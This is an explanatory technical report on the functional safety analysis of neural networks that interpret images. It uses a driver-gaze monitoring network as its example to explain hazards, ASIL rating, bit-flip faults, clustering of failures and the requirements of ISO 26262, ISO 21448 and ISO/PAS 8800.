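# Functional safety analysis of neural networks that interpret images: finding and treating their unsafe conditions

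## What functional safety asks of a neural network that interprets images

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that keeps electrical and electronic systems from injuring people when they go wrong. ISO 26262 defines it for the car industry as the "absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour", and ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), the standard numbered ISO 21448, repeats this wording. In everyday use, the term also covers a related field, the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which deals with systems that have no fault but are still not good enough for the situation they are in. A third document, ISO/PAS 8800, covers artificial intelligence.

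Both fields now have to deal with deep neural networks (DNNs), programs that learn from example images how to interpret new ones. Cars use them for emergency braking, changing lanes and monitoring the driver. No programmer writes the rules a DNN uses to tell a closed eye from an open one, so engineers cannot read those rules to find out when they will fail. Instead, engineers collect the images that the network gets wrong, look for circumstances that these images share, judge whether an error in any of those circumstances could hurt someone, and then change the network or the equipment around it.

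### A system that watches the driver's eyes

IEE, a Luxembourg supplier of sensing equipment for cars, has been developing a system that uses images from a camera on the instrument panel to determine where a driver is looking. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) describes one of several designs that IEE was evaluating for feasibility. It contains three DNNs. One finds landmarks on the face, so that software can crop the image down to the eyes. The other two each classify the gaze of one eye into one of eight directions: top left, top centre, top right, middle left, middle right, bottom left, bottom centre or bottom right. Each direction is a 45-degree sector of a circle. Top centre, for instance, runs from 67.5 to 112.5 degrees. The classes leave out an important case, an eye that looks at the middle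 of the circle.

A system of this kind can trigger the distraction warning that EU law now requires. According to Europalov, a Norwegian tracker of EU legislation, the requirement applied to new types of passenger and goods vehicles from 7 July 2024 and to all new ones from 7 July 2026. Under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023), a car travelling at 50 km/h or more must warn the driver once their gaze has rested for 3.5 seconds in a zone that lies, roughly, more than 30 degrees below eye level. This zone includes the driver's lap and often the infotainment screen. A car at 50 km/h covers about 49 metres in that time.

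### Hazards, malfunctions and insufficiencies

Suppose that IEE's gaze networks supply such a warning, that the driver looks down at a phone, and that the networks return "top centre". No warning sounds, but nobody has been harmed yet. In the ISO 26262 definitions, which the glossary page *ISO 26262 용어* reproduces, harm is physical injury or damage to a person's health, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The hazard here is a moving car whose driver is looking at a phone and gets no warning, and it leads to harm only if something is in the way.

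The opposite error is also a problem. If the networks return "bottom centre" for an attentive driver, the car warns him for no reason. The European Commission requires manufacturers to minimise such false alarms and to let the driver switch off the warning or the whole system. A driver who is tired of false alarms may well do so.

The warning may fail to come because of a malfunction, such as a loose camera connector, a memory fault that alters the stored network, or a programming mistake that swaps the left and right eyes. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. But the answer can also be wrong when every part works as designed. The ISO 21448 term for this is *functional insufficiency*, and ISO lists the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms among the causes within that standard's scope.

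An insufficiency can lie in the specification or in the performance, and the gaze network has examples of both. When Fahmy and colleagues examined its failures, they found eyes looking at the middle of the circle that the network had labelled top centre or top left. None of the eight labels was correct for these eyes, so the specification needs a ninth class, and more training on the same labels cannot fix the problem. The researchers also found eyes whose pupil was barely visible. If the right label exists for such an eye and the network misses it, the insufficiency is in the performance.

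Throughout this field, a *failure* is an output that is wrong by a stated criterion. A network that picks a class fails when it picks the wrong one. For a network that returns a number, an expert has to set an error threshold. For example, IEE's engineers allow an average error of four pixels for a network that locates points on the face.

One failure on one image is of little use to a safety engineer. If the network fails on a head turned by 43 degrees, the engineer needs to know whether it tends to fail on all heads turned by more than 40. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) gives this example and a compound one, in which the driver has turned his head beyond a certain angle and a shadow lies on his face. An *unsafe condition* is a describable circumstance of this sort, in which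 the network tends to fail and the failure can contribute to a hazard. People can estimate how often drivers will meet a condition once it is described, which they can't do from a folder of misread images.

Whether a condition should be treated also depends on where the makers intend the system to work. The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions for which they design it, such as light, weather, road type or time of day. For a driver monitor, the driver matters as much as the road, and the domain can be wide. Euro NCAP, the European car-rating body, awards points under its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), which requires the monitor to work for drivers from about 16 to 80 years old, for all six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, for eyelid openings from 6 to 12 millimetres, and in light from 100,000 lux by day down to 1 lux at night. The monitor may stop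 working when the driver wears very dark sunglasses, provided that the car notifies the driver within ten seconds.

The EU spot check is narrower. Unless the manufacturer chooses otherwise, the test driver wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no facial hair except eyebrows. A car can therefore pass even if its network fails on drivers with beards, whom any reasonable domain would include.

### How the network arrives at an answer

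To a computer an image is a grid of numbers. A DNN passes these numbers through a series of *layers*, each of which consists of many small computing units, the *neurons*. A neuron multiplies every number that reaches it by a weight, adds up the products and puts the sum through a simple fixed function. The result is the neuron's *activation*, and it goes on to the next layer. In symbols, with inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ, a constant b and the fixed function f:

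a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The last layer of the gaze network holds one score for each of the eight directions, and the highest score is the answer.

A training procedure sets the network's weights. It runs images through the network, compares each answer with the image's label, and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the answers closer to the labels. These images are the *training set*. The gaze network's training set had 61,063 images, and the procedure went through all of them ten times. Engineers then run the trained network on a separate *test set* to measure its *accuracy*, the share of images it answers correctly.

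Both sets came from UnityEyes, a simulator that renders pictures of the eye region from a 3D model. A simulator can produce hundreds of images in a few hours and label each one with the gaze angle used to render it. IEE also trains on images from real driving scenes, but the published figures for the gaze network are based only on rendered images.

In ordinary software, an engineer can search for the line that handles a turned head, and finding none is also informative. A DNN has no such line. The gaze network follows AlexNet, a common design for image classification, whose eighth layer alone yields 169 × 256 = 43,264 values for every image. None of these values is labelled "head angle" or "shadow". Whatever the network has learnt about turned heads is in weights that also affect its answer for every other image. An engineer with all the weights can recompute any single answer exactly and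 still have no list of the situations in which the answers are wrong.

### What an accuracy of 95.95% leaves out

On 132,630 test images, the gaze network reached an accuracy of 95.95%, close to the 96.84% it reached on the training set. It failed on the other 5,371 images. Although most developers would be content with this accuracy, a safety analysis has to find out which circumstances the failures share and whether any of those circumstances is dangerous.

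Two networks could both score 95.95% yet differ in safety, depending on whether their failures share a cause. Assume a camera delivers 30 images a second, which makes 105 images in the 3.5 seconds before a warning is due. If a network failed on 4% of images purely at random, it would get about four of the 105 wrong, and a simple majority vote over time would remove those errors. But a turned head or a shadow on a face lasts for a while. If a network fails whenever the pupil is barely visible, it can fail on all 105 images in a row, and then no vote will help.

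Accuracy counts all wrong answers equally, even though some matter more for safety than others. Many of the gaze network's failures lie close to the boundary between two sectors. Mistaking top right for top centre doesn't affect a warning about drivers who look down, but mistaking bottom for middle can prevent the warning.

The accuracy figure also depends on what the test set contains. UnityEyes draws the horizontal head angle uniformly from 160 degrees (head turned right) to 220 degrees (head turned left). Near these limits one eye is barely visible and the predicted gaze may be inaccurate, but very few images show such angles, as Fahmy and colleagues point out. The outermost degree on each side accounts for about one image in thirty, or some 4,400 images. If the network failed on a quarter of these, its accuracy would drop by less than one percentage point. Drivers turn their heads far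 to the side more often than the test set reflects. Euro NCAP has a class of distraction tests, named after the owl, in which the driver turns his head to a side window, the passenger's face or the footwell. The test set therefore has few images of some of the head positions that a distraction monitor is meant to detect.

Another weakness is that UnityEyes does not let the user control the face, so the gaze network was trained and tested on the same few face models. IEE's head-pose network had a stricter test. The researchers trained it on six face models and tested it on a different one, and its accuracy fell from 94.45% in training to 44.07% in testing. They attributed the gap partly to a harder task and more varied images, so one should not expect the gaze network's accuracy to fall as far on new faces, but its 95.95% accuracy does not rule out a drop.

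*Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023), a later study with IEE's networks, distinguishes model-level testing, in which engineers test a DNN by itself, from system-level testing, in which the DNN runs inside the complete system. The 5,371 failures come from a model-level test, and the complete system might fail less or more often. In a car, the second eye or the images a moment later might correct some of these failures. But the test used ready-made pictures of eyes, so it could not show what happens when the cropping network cuts out the wrong part of the face.

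Accuracy is still useful. The 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448 let engineers set a numerical target as evidence that unsafe situations are unlikely. But *HUDD* (Fahmy, Pastore and Briand, 2022) notes that the document also warned that such targets are not enough and that engineers remain liable for hazardous scenarios that the test set underrepresents.

### The work in order, and who does it

Job titles differ between companies, but the work has a natural order, and each step produces a document that the next step depends on.

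| Step | Who does it | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Set requirements | Safety engineers of the carmaker and the supplier | A specification: the required performance, the operational design domain, the criterion for a failure |
| Collect failures | The supplier's DNN developers and testers | A test report, with all failure-inducing images |
| Group them | A clustering program, which the developers run | The failure clusters and the program's settings |
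| Name the condition | Engineers who inspect the clusters | A list of unsafe conditions, with example images |
| Judge the risk | Safety engineers, with the carmaker's knowledge of the vehicle | A risk evaluation for each condition |
| Choose a countermeasure | System designers and DNN developers | A record of the change and of the new test results |
| Argue safety | A safety engineer writes, an independent assessor examines | The safety case |

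A clustering algorithm automatically sorted the gaze network's 5,371 failures into 16 clusters. It doesn't label the clusters, so an engineer has to look at the images and recognise that in one cluster the eyelid covers the pupil and in another the gaze lies on the line between two sectors.

The appropriate remedy depends on that name. Fahmy and colleagues retrain the network with more images of the same sort when failures occur near a sector line or involve kinds of face that the training set lacks. A second camera at another angle may also help with the borderline cases. They call for a new output class for the eye that looks at the middle. One of the 16 clusters requires no change to the network, because it contains face positions that a real driver is unlikely to adopt and that the simulator produced only because its users could not fully control it.

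Risk is harder for one company to judge alone. IEE knows when its network fails. The carmaker knows at what speeds the function is active, what else in the car would detect an inattentive driver, and who buys the car. Both kinds of knowledge are needed to estimate how often a shadow falls across a turned face and what happens when it does, so ISO 26262 includes requirements for the relations between customers and suppliers.

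The assessor is usually from outside the project and knows the work through its documents. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of ISO 26262, defines a confirmation review as confirmation that a document of this kind offers "sufficient and convincing evidence" of its contribution to functional safety. An assessor can pick one unsafe condition, such as the barely visible pupil, and check the file for the images that revealed it, the estimate of how often drivers will meet it, the change made to address it, and the later test under the same circumstances. If any of these is missing, high accuracy on the whole test set does not make up for it.

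## Which safety standards apply, and what each requires

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) matter most when assessing the safety of a car in series production: ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, and ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both to components that learn from data. None of the three is a law, but carmakers commonly write them into their contracts with suppliers.

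Each document mixes requirements with guidance. ISO uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and an annex labelled *informative* contains only explanation. All of Part 10 of ISO 26262 is informative, and if it conflicts with another part, the other part takes precedence. A supplier that claims conformity has to account for every requirement that applies to its product.

### ISO 26262: rating the hazard

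The work begins with the vehicle, before anyone looks at the network. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) contains the requirements for this phase. Engineers define the *item*, which is the complete function in the car, such as the distraction warning with its camera, networks and buzzer. They then carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment. For each way in which the item could misbehave and each driving situation in which that could matter, they choose a class on three scales:

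- *Severity* runs from S1, light or moderate injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal ones.
- *Exposure* is how often the driving situation arises. It runs from E1, very rarely, to E4, more than 10% of driving time. E3 stands for 1% to 10%.
- *Controllability* is how well the people involved can still avoid the harm. In C1 at least 99% of drivers would manage it, in C2 at least 90%, and in C3 fewer than that.

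The three classes together give the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how rigorous the rest of the work must be. D is the strictest level and A the mildest. QM, for quality management, means that the company's ordinary quality procedures are enough. For hazards of severity S3, the scheme looks like this:

| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
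| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | C | D |

The sum of the severity, exposure and controllability class numbers determines the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL): 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM (quality management), which means no ASIL is assigned.

The row for E3 applies to a distraction warning that stays silent at 50 km/h, if we assume that drivers spend a few per cent of their time looking down long enough to need the warning. The severity is S3 because a collision with a pedestrian at that speed can be fatal. Most drivers will look up in time anyway, and if 95% do, the controllability is C2 and the hazard gets ASIL B. If the carmaker also uses the same gaze networks in a motorway function that steers by itself and relies on them to tell whether the driver is ready to take over, fewer drivers could avoid harm in that situation. The controllability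 then becomes C3 and the level rises to ASIL C, even with the networks unchanged.

Engineers rate each hazard as if the malfunction had already happened, so a supplier cannot lower the ASIL by raising the network's accuracy from 96% to 99%. They assign the hazard's ASIL to a *safety goal*, such as "warn a driver who looks down for too long", and then to the requirements on each component. Designers can sometimes split a requirement between independent components at lower ASILs, which is called ASIL decomposition.

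The assessment is mandatory, but the percentages behind the classes come from Annex B, which is informative (not binding) according to the table of contents published by DIN, the German standards body. Two carmakers can therefore rate the same hazard differently and both conform, so an assessor should examine the reasons for each class before looking at the resulting letter.

### Software methods written for code

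Part 6 of ISO 26262 covers software and contains tables of methods. Each method has a mark for each ASIL: "++" for highly recommended, "+" for recommended, and "o" for no recommendation either way. In the table on handling errors, for example, graceful degradation (falling back to a reduced but safe function) has "++" at ASIL C and D, while independent parallel redundancy has "++" only at D. A project does not have to use every recommended method, but it has to give a rationale for any it leaves out.

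Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, assessed which methods in these tables make sense for machine learning. They counted 75 software methods in the standard's first edition (2011), of which 34 apply to single units of software and the rest to the architecture. They sorted the 34 into three groups. Some fit a trained model as they stand, mostly those that treat a component as a black box, such as testing at the boundaries of the input range. Others need adapting. For example, a walk-through, in which colleagues read the code together, has no direct equivalent for a file of weights. About 40% of the 34 (roughly 14), such as a rule against using the same variable name twice, do not apply to neural networks at all.

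Salay and colleagues found that most of the highly recommended methods that fit machine learning belong to the lower ASILs, so a network with a demanding safety goal gets the least help. This classification is their own judgement, and it assumes that machine learning is confined to single units connected by ordinary code. They doubted that the concept of a software unit applies to a network that turns camera images directly into steering commands, because retraining can rearrange the network's internal structure arbitrarily.

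The lack of a rule about variable names is a minor problem. Such a rule helps people spot mistakes when they read the program, and Salay and colleagues suggest that the standard should define required methods by their purpose, so that a supplier could offer another way of making the component easier to understand. The lack of a specification is a harder problem. ISO 26262 follows the *V model*, in which engineers break requirements down step by step on the left side and test the result of each step on the right. To do this, they need a written description of what each component should do. A DNN has a training set instead, which is always incomplete. Salay and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a full specification for recognising a pedestrian, since people learn such categories partly from examples.

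They propose partial specifications instead. For example, if no pedestrian is taller than nine feet, a simple check can discard any "pedestrian" above that height. For the gaze networks, a similar check could flag a result in which the left eye looks up and the right eye looks down. They also want requirements on the training set and measures of how well it covers the possible inputs. For high ASILs, they want fault tolerance around the network as well, because they think better data alone is unlikely to make the error rate low enough.

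Later work has addressed much of this, though mostly outside ISO 26262. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) adapted each requirement in Part 6 to supervised learning (training on labelled examples) and added new ones to fill gaps. Salay and colleagues had asked for the definition of hazard to include harm without a malfunction, and ISO 21448 now covers a large share of such cases. ISO/PAS 8800 has a full clause on data, an annex that compares ISO 26262 with the needs of machine learning, and another on how to identify software units inside a neural network. Both annexes are informative (non-binding), so a supplier who replaces a code-reading method can cite them in support but still has to convince the assessor that the replacement does the same job.

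### Why a flipped bit still matters

The chip that runs a DNN can fail in ways unrelated to training. For example, a particle strike or a worn memory cell can turn a stored 0 into a 1. ISO 26262's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* addresses such failures. It covers hardware design, metrics for the hardware architecture, and an evaluation of how often random hardware failures would violate a safety goal. For ASIL D, the usual target is fewer than 10⁻⁸ such violations per hour, or one in 100 million hours.

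To see what one bit can do, consider a weight of 0.5 stored in the common 32-bit format. One bit holds the sign s, eight hold an exponent e, and 23 hold a fraction f between 0 and 1. The value is

(−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + f)

A weight of 0.5 has an exponent e of 126, or 01111110 in binary, and a fraction of zero. If the exponent's first bit flips, e becomes 11111110, or 254, and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

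An engineer can inject every possible single fault into this weight on paper:

| Bit that flips | Number of bits | The weight of 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Top exponent bit | 1 | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 | 1.0 |
| Any other exponent bit | 6 | between 0.125 and about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Sign | 1 | −0.5 |
| Fraction | 23 | between 0.50000006 and 0.75 |

Most of these changes would be negligible among the thousands of other products that the network adds up, but the flip in the top exponent bit would not. Suppose the damaged weight is in the last layer of the gaze network and feeds the score for "top centre". Whenever the neuron whose output it multiplies is active, that score exceeds the other seven, whatever the driver is doing, until the computer reloads its weights. A majority vote over several seconds cannot correct the error, since every vote uses the same damaged weight.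 Networks that store weights as 8-bit whole numbers are less vulnerable, because no single flip can take a value outside a narrow range.

Error-correcting memory is the standard protection. A common design adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data, which can repair any single flipped bit and detect any two. Part 6 also lists correcting codes for data, marked "+" at every ASIL. These codes protect stored values, but they don't detect or correct errors made by the circuit that multiplies those values. A range limit can help with such errors. Developers record the largest activation that each layer produces on the training images and have the software cap activations at that value. An erroneous value of 10³⁸ is then reduced enough that the other activations can often outweigh it. The limit does not detect a weight that has changed from 0.5 to −0.5.

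Sources differ on how well the hardware methods carry over to neural networks. Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026), a trade article, claims that fault injection and calculations of diagnostic coverage "do not translate cleanly". Salay and colleagues classed fault injection among the methods that fit, since a tester can break connections or change weights at random and watch the output. Both can be right, because injecting a fault is easy but measuring its effect takes more work. A changed activation is not in itself a failure, so the tester needs many images and a clear failure criterion to find out how often the answer changes.

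If images from the road were like those in its test set, the gaze network would give about 4,400 wrong answers per hour at 30 images a second. This figure can't be compared directly with the hardware target of 10⁻⁸, because few of the wrong answers would lead to a missed warning, let alone an injury. But they occur even when the hardware has no fault, and ISO 26262 expressly excludes a system's *nominal performance*, meaning how well it works when nothing is wrong with it.

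The draft of Part 5 for the third edition repeats the exclusion. ISO opened a ballot on it on 14 October 2026, which runs into early January 2027, and opened one on Part 10 the same day. The certification company UL, in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), expected publication in 2027 and listed artificial intelligence among the subjects that need updating. The 2018 edition therefore still applies in December 2026. It will still apply to many current projects after the new edition comes out, because the draft exempts systems already under development at that point. If engineers alter such a system later, they will have to adapt the safety work to the change.

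### ISO 21448: conditions nobody has thought of

The gaze network has trouble with barely visible pupils. This is a functional insufficiency, so ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) applies. By its own description, the standard is an argument framework with guidance on measures, so its detailed advice leaves much more for the project to decide than Part 5 of ISO 26262 does, although it is a full International Standard.

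Its central idea is the *triggering condition*, a specific circumstance in a driving scenario that sets off a hazardous reaction. It causes harm only when combined with a functional insufficiency. For example, low sun casts a shadow across the face of a driver who has turned towards his phone. The network was trained on too few shadowed, turned faces, so it returns "top centre" and no warning sounds. A network trained on more such faces would handle the same scenario correctly, and on an empty road nobody would be hurt even without the warning.

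ISO 21448 sorts all the scenarios a system may meet into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a bare face in daylight, which the network reads correctly | Area 2: a barely visible pupil, after the engineers have found the problem |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: an unusual hat that nobody has tested and that does no harm | Area 3: a barely visible pupil, before anyone has noticed |

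The purpose of the work is to shrink the two hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. Search and testing move scenarios from area 3 to area 2. A countermeasure, such as retraining, a second camera or a limit on when the function may operate, moves them from area 2 to area 1. Sorting the network's 5,371 failures into clusters is part of the search. It can reveal only conditions that occur in the test images, so a driver with a scarf over his mouth remains in area 3 if no test image shows such a driver.

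Area 3 is also why a numerical target is not enough. Suppose the carmaker accepts one dangerous missed warning in a million hours of driving. If such events occur independently at a rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence that the rate is below the target, this chance must be at most 5% when λ equals the target. T must then be about 3/λ, or three million hours without an event. At an average of 50 km/h, that is 150 million kilometres.

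Even a company that could afford this would learn only about the mixture of drivers, roads and weather it had tested, and only about one version of the network. Salay and colleagues point out that training can produce a structurally different network even when the training set stays the same, which makes it hard to reuse an earlier assessment. A rate, like an accuracy figure, can also hide failures that share a cause. For example, a warning that never works for two drivers in a thousand and always works for the rest still works 99.8% of the time. A list of triggering conditions, with evidence on each, would reveal such failures.

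The standard does not cover deliberate misuse, which ISO calls feature abuse, or existing functions for which engineers already have trusted test methods, such as airbags and stability control. ISO marked the 2022 edition for revision on 14 October 2025, and its catalogue listed the next edition as a working draft in July 2026. The 2022 edition remains valid until the new one appears.

### ISO/PAS 8800: a framework for the part that learns

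ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) is the first ISO document on AI safety written specifically for cars. The letters PAS stand for Publicly Available Specification, a form that ISO can issue before an International Standard is ready. Its scope, as ISO defines it, includes AI elements in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, and three sources of unsafe behaviour:

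- *Output insufficiencies*, where the network works as built and gives a poor answer, as with the barely visible pupil.
- *Systematic errors*, where somebody made a mistake that every copy of the product shares. A conversion tool that rounds the weights wrongly on their way to the car's chip would be an example.
- *Random hardware errors*, such as the flipped exponent bit.

The document covers both malfunctions and insufficiencies, which the older standards treat separately. It tailors ISO 26262 for malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 for insufficiencies. It also applies to some systems that ISO 21448 does not cover. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to improve its performance but doesn't need situational awareness, the subject of ISO 21448. Hazard analysis is outside the document's scope, so the project takes its ASIL and list of hazards from the vehicle-level work.

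The *AI safety life cycle* starts from the safety requirements assigned to the AI system during the vehicle-level work. Engineers refine these into requirements on the network, define the range of inputs it must handle and set performance thresholds. They choose the type of network and the measures around it, specify and collect the data, and train and test the network. They then carry out a safety analysis to find the causes of the remaining errors. Clustering failure-inducing images fits under the part of the safety analysis clause that covers analysis based on test results. The cycle is iterative, so engineers who find a cluster of misread turned heads, for example, return to the data, requirements or architecture. The work continues after the sale with field monitoring, retraining and a new approval for the retrained network.

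The clause on data has no counterpart in ISO 26262. It sets out a separate life cycle for datasets, with a safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. For the gaze network, the safety analysis would reveal early that its rendered images include few heads turned far to the side and only a few face models. A requirement could then read "at least 2,000 images for every five degrees of head angle, spread evenly over at least 50 faces". Verification would count the images, and validation would examine whether rendered eyes resemble those of real drivers closely enough for the purpose, which counting cannot establish.

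All this evidence goes into an *assurance argument*, a reasoned case that the AI system is safe enough for this particular vehicle. The clause on assurance describes the argument's context, the categories of evidence, and how to evaluate the result. It also covers numerical targets together with qualitative arguments.

ISO/PAS 8800 sets general requirements but leaves many of the details to the supplier. It has a clause called "Requirements for conformity", and each of the main clauses, from safety management to confidence in development tools, has a subsection headed "General requirements". But the introduction says "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for acceptably low risk, because uses of AI vary so widely and the technology changes so fast. All eight annexes, including the example of an assurance argument and the list of performance metrics, are informative, which means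 they are not binding. The document also leaves out the details of particular methods, and ISO gives deep neural networks as an example. A supplier must therefore have requirements for its dataset, but it has to decide and defend whether 2,000 images per head angle are enough. Embedded Computing Design describes the document as requiring teams to show that a car enforces the limits of safe operation while it drives, which can mislead readers about how much of it is binding.

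ISO is already replacing the document, and changed its status to "to be revised" on 10 February 2026, fourteen months after publication. It first planned successors in the same PAS form but dropped them, the second on 16 March 2026, and now plans full International Standards instead. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, entered the work programme on 7 October 2026. Part 2 is to cover general requirements and the life cycle, and later parts are to give more detailed requirements for machine learning. At its last recorded stage, in March 2026, Part 2 was still a proposal. A project that needs an AI safety document in December 2026 therefore has only the 2024 edition, and would do well to name that edition in its contracts.

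### Outside the car industry

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the general standard for functional safety, and committees in many industries derive their own from it. It grades safety functions by Safety Integrity Level (SIL), from 1 to 4. The edition in force dates from 2010. Voting on the first part of the third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. The new edition will mention AI as a "software technology class" but refer readers to other documents for most of the substance. One of these is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, which is a technical report and therefore guidance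 only. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard a machine controlled by AI, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. It also divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and no sufficient methods are yet known for Class III. A successor, TS 22440, will have three parts. DIN describes the first part as requirements for use alongside functional safety standards, the second gives guidance, and the third gives examples. According to ISO/IEC, voting on the committee draft of the third part closed on 11 April 2026, so TR 5469 remains the document to use until TS 22440 is published.

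Aviation has the same difficulty with specifications as the car industry. Its software standard, DO-178C, requires developers to trace code back to written requirements, and a trained network has no code that can be traced this way. European railways use EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023 and grades software by SIL. For machinery, IEC aligned the definitions in IEC 62061 with those in IEC 61508. A separate ISO machinery draft, numbered 6135, excludes machines that go on learning after development, so it could cover a network with fixed weights but not one that adapts to each operator.

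For the gaze network, the documents divide the work as follows:

| Standard | Kind of failure addressed | Evidence expected |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Malfunctions: broken hardware and mistakes in design or software | Hazard analysis with an ASIL and reasons for each class; software methods used, with a rationale for those left out; hardware metrics and failure rates |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Functional insufficiencies in a system without faults, and foreseeable misuse | Triggering conditions and tests of each; validation results showing that the risk from unknown conditions is acceptably low |
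| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements | Safety requirements on the network; dataset requirements and checks; test results and analysis of errors; an assurance argument; a plan for monitoring in the field |
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Failures of electrical and electronic safety systems in any industry without its own standard | A SIL for each safety function; records of the measures that this level calls for |
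| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), with TS 22440 to follow | Risks from AI inside, beside or in the making of a safety function | As guidance only: the use and class of the AI technology, and methods chosen to match |

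## Setting requirements on the network and collecting its failures

ISO/PAS 8800 calls for safety requirements on the network but lets the supplier set the numerical values. The vehicle-level analysis deals with drivers, speeds and injuries, while the gaze network outputs one of eight directions for a single picture of an eye. Engineers have to relate these outputs to the vehicle-level analysis before they can decide which ones are failures and start collecting them.

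### From a hazard to a limit on consecutive misses

The table works through one chain for the distraction warning. The 50 km/h and the 3.5 seconds come from EU law, and all the other numbers are illustrative.

| Step | Result for the gaze network |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A car travels at 50 km/h or more while the driver looks down and gets no warning |
| Safety goal | The car warns a driver who keeps looking down |
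| Tolerable duration | The warning is due after 3.5 seconds and must sound within 5 |
| Warning logic | A timer runs while the network reports a downward gaze. It ignores interruptions of up to 10 images and restarts after a longer one |
| Requirement on the network | In at least 99.9% of long downward glances, no more than 10 misses in a row, under each condition in the operational design domain |

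A *miss* is an image of a driver looking down for which the network does not return one of the three bottom directions, so confusing bottom left with bottom centre is not a miss. At 30 images a second, 10 misses last a third of a second. If a run of 11 misses ends two seconds into the glance, the timer restarts and the warning sounds after 5.5 seconds, half a second too late. Permitting longer interruptions would make the network's task easier, but the timer would then also ignore real glances at the road.

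Suppose the network missed each image independently with probability p. A glance of 105 images has 95 places where a run of 11 can start, so the chance of such a run is at most

95 × p¹¹

For p = 0.04 this is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. Even a network that missed three images in ten would meet the requirement. In practice, only misses that share a lasting cause can violate it, so the requirement has to hold under each condition separately.

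Showing with 95% confidence that the network meets this requirement takes about 3,000 glances per condition without a violation. The gaze network's 132,630 test images cannot be used for this because they are separate pictures, not sequences. SMIRK, a published demonstrator of braking for pedestrians, also has a requirement on consecutive images.

### Looking for dangerous conditions before testing

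The phrase "under each condition" means that engineers need a list of conditions, which they can begin before they have a network. Safety engineers have long used three methods for this kind of work, but all three need some adjustment for machine learning.

Chemical engineers developed *hazard and operability analysis* (HAZOP) for process plants. A team takes each quantity in the design, such as the flow in a pipe, and combines it with guidewords like "no", "more", "less" and "other than". For each combination, the team asks what could cause it and what its consequences would be. For a vision system, the team analyses the path of light from its source to the camera instead of the flow through pipes. "More" light on the face could mean low sun, "less" eye opening could mean a squint, and "other than" a bare face could mean sunglasses or a mask.

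Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2017), in *How Good Is My Test Data?*, applied HAZOP to computer vision in general and produced a checklist of more than 900 hazards. They then marked where these hazards occur in Middlebury and KITTI, two popular test sets for stereo vision, which estimates distance from a pair of images. Six stereo algorithms did clearly worse where the hazards were present. Guidewords can therefore predict which images will be difficult, at least for stereo vision. A project still has to narrow such a list to the hazards that can occur in front of its own camera.

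In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part of a system can fail, with causes and effects, and rank the entries. They cannot usefully list the failure modes of a single neuron, so for machine learning they can analyse the steps that produce and run the network: collecting images, labelling, training, conversion for the car's chip, and operation. For the gaze network, they could record under labelling that the simulator assigns a gaze angle even to an eye whose lid hides the pupil, so the network learns to guess a direction for closed eyes.

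*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. Engineers draw the controller, its actions and its feedback. For each action, they ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, to perform it, to perform it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon. In the gaze system, the controller is the warning logic, the action is the warning, and the network supplies the feedback. By asking about omission, engineers can find a weakness in the timer above. A driver who looks up for 0.4 seconds in every three never gets a warning, even if the network interprets every image correctly, so collecting images that make the network fail would not reveal this weakness.

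### Which answers count as failures

The studies with IEE's networks and two public driving networks used these criteria:

| Output | Failure criterion | Failures in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction (8 classes) | Wrong class | 5,371 of 132,630 |
| Rear-seat occupancy (3 classes) | Wrong class | 884 of 3,427 |
| 27 landmarks on a face | Average error above 4 pixels | 1,554 of 2,825 |
| Steering angle | Error above 0.18 (see below) | 7,169 of 45,406 |
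| Positions of cars | At least one car more than 10 pixels off | 444 of 4,996 |

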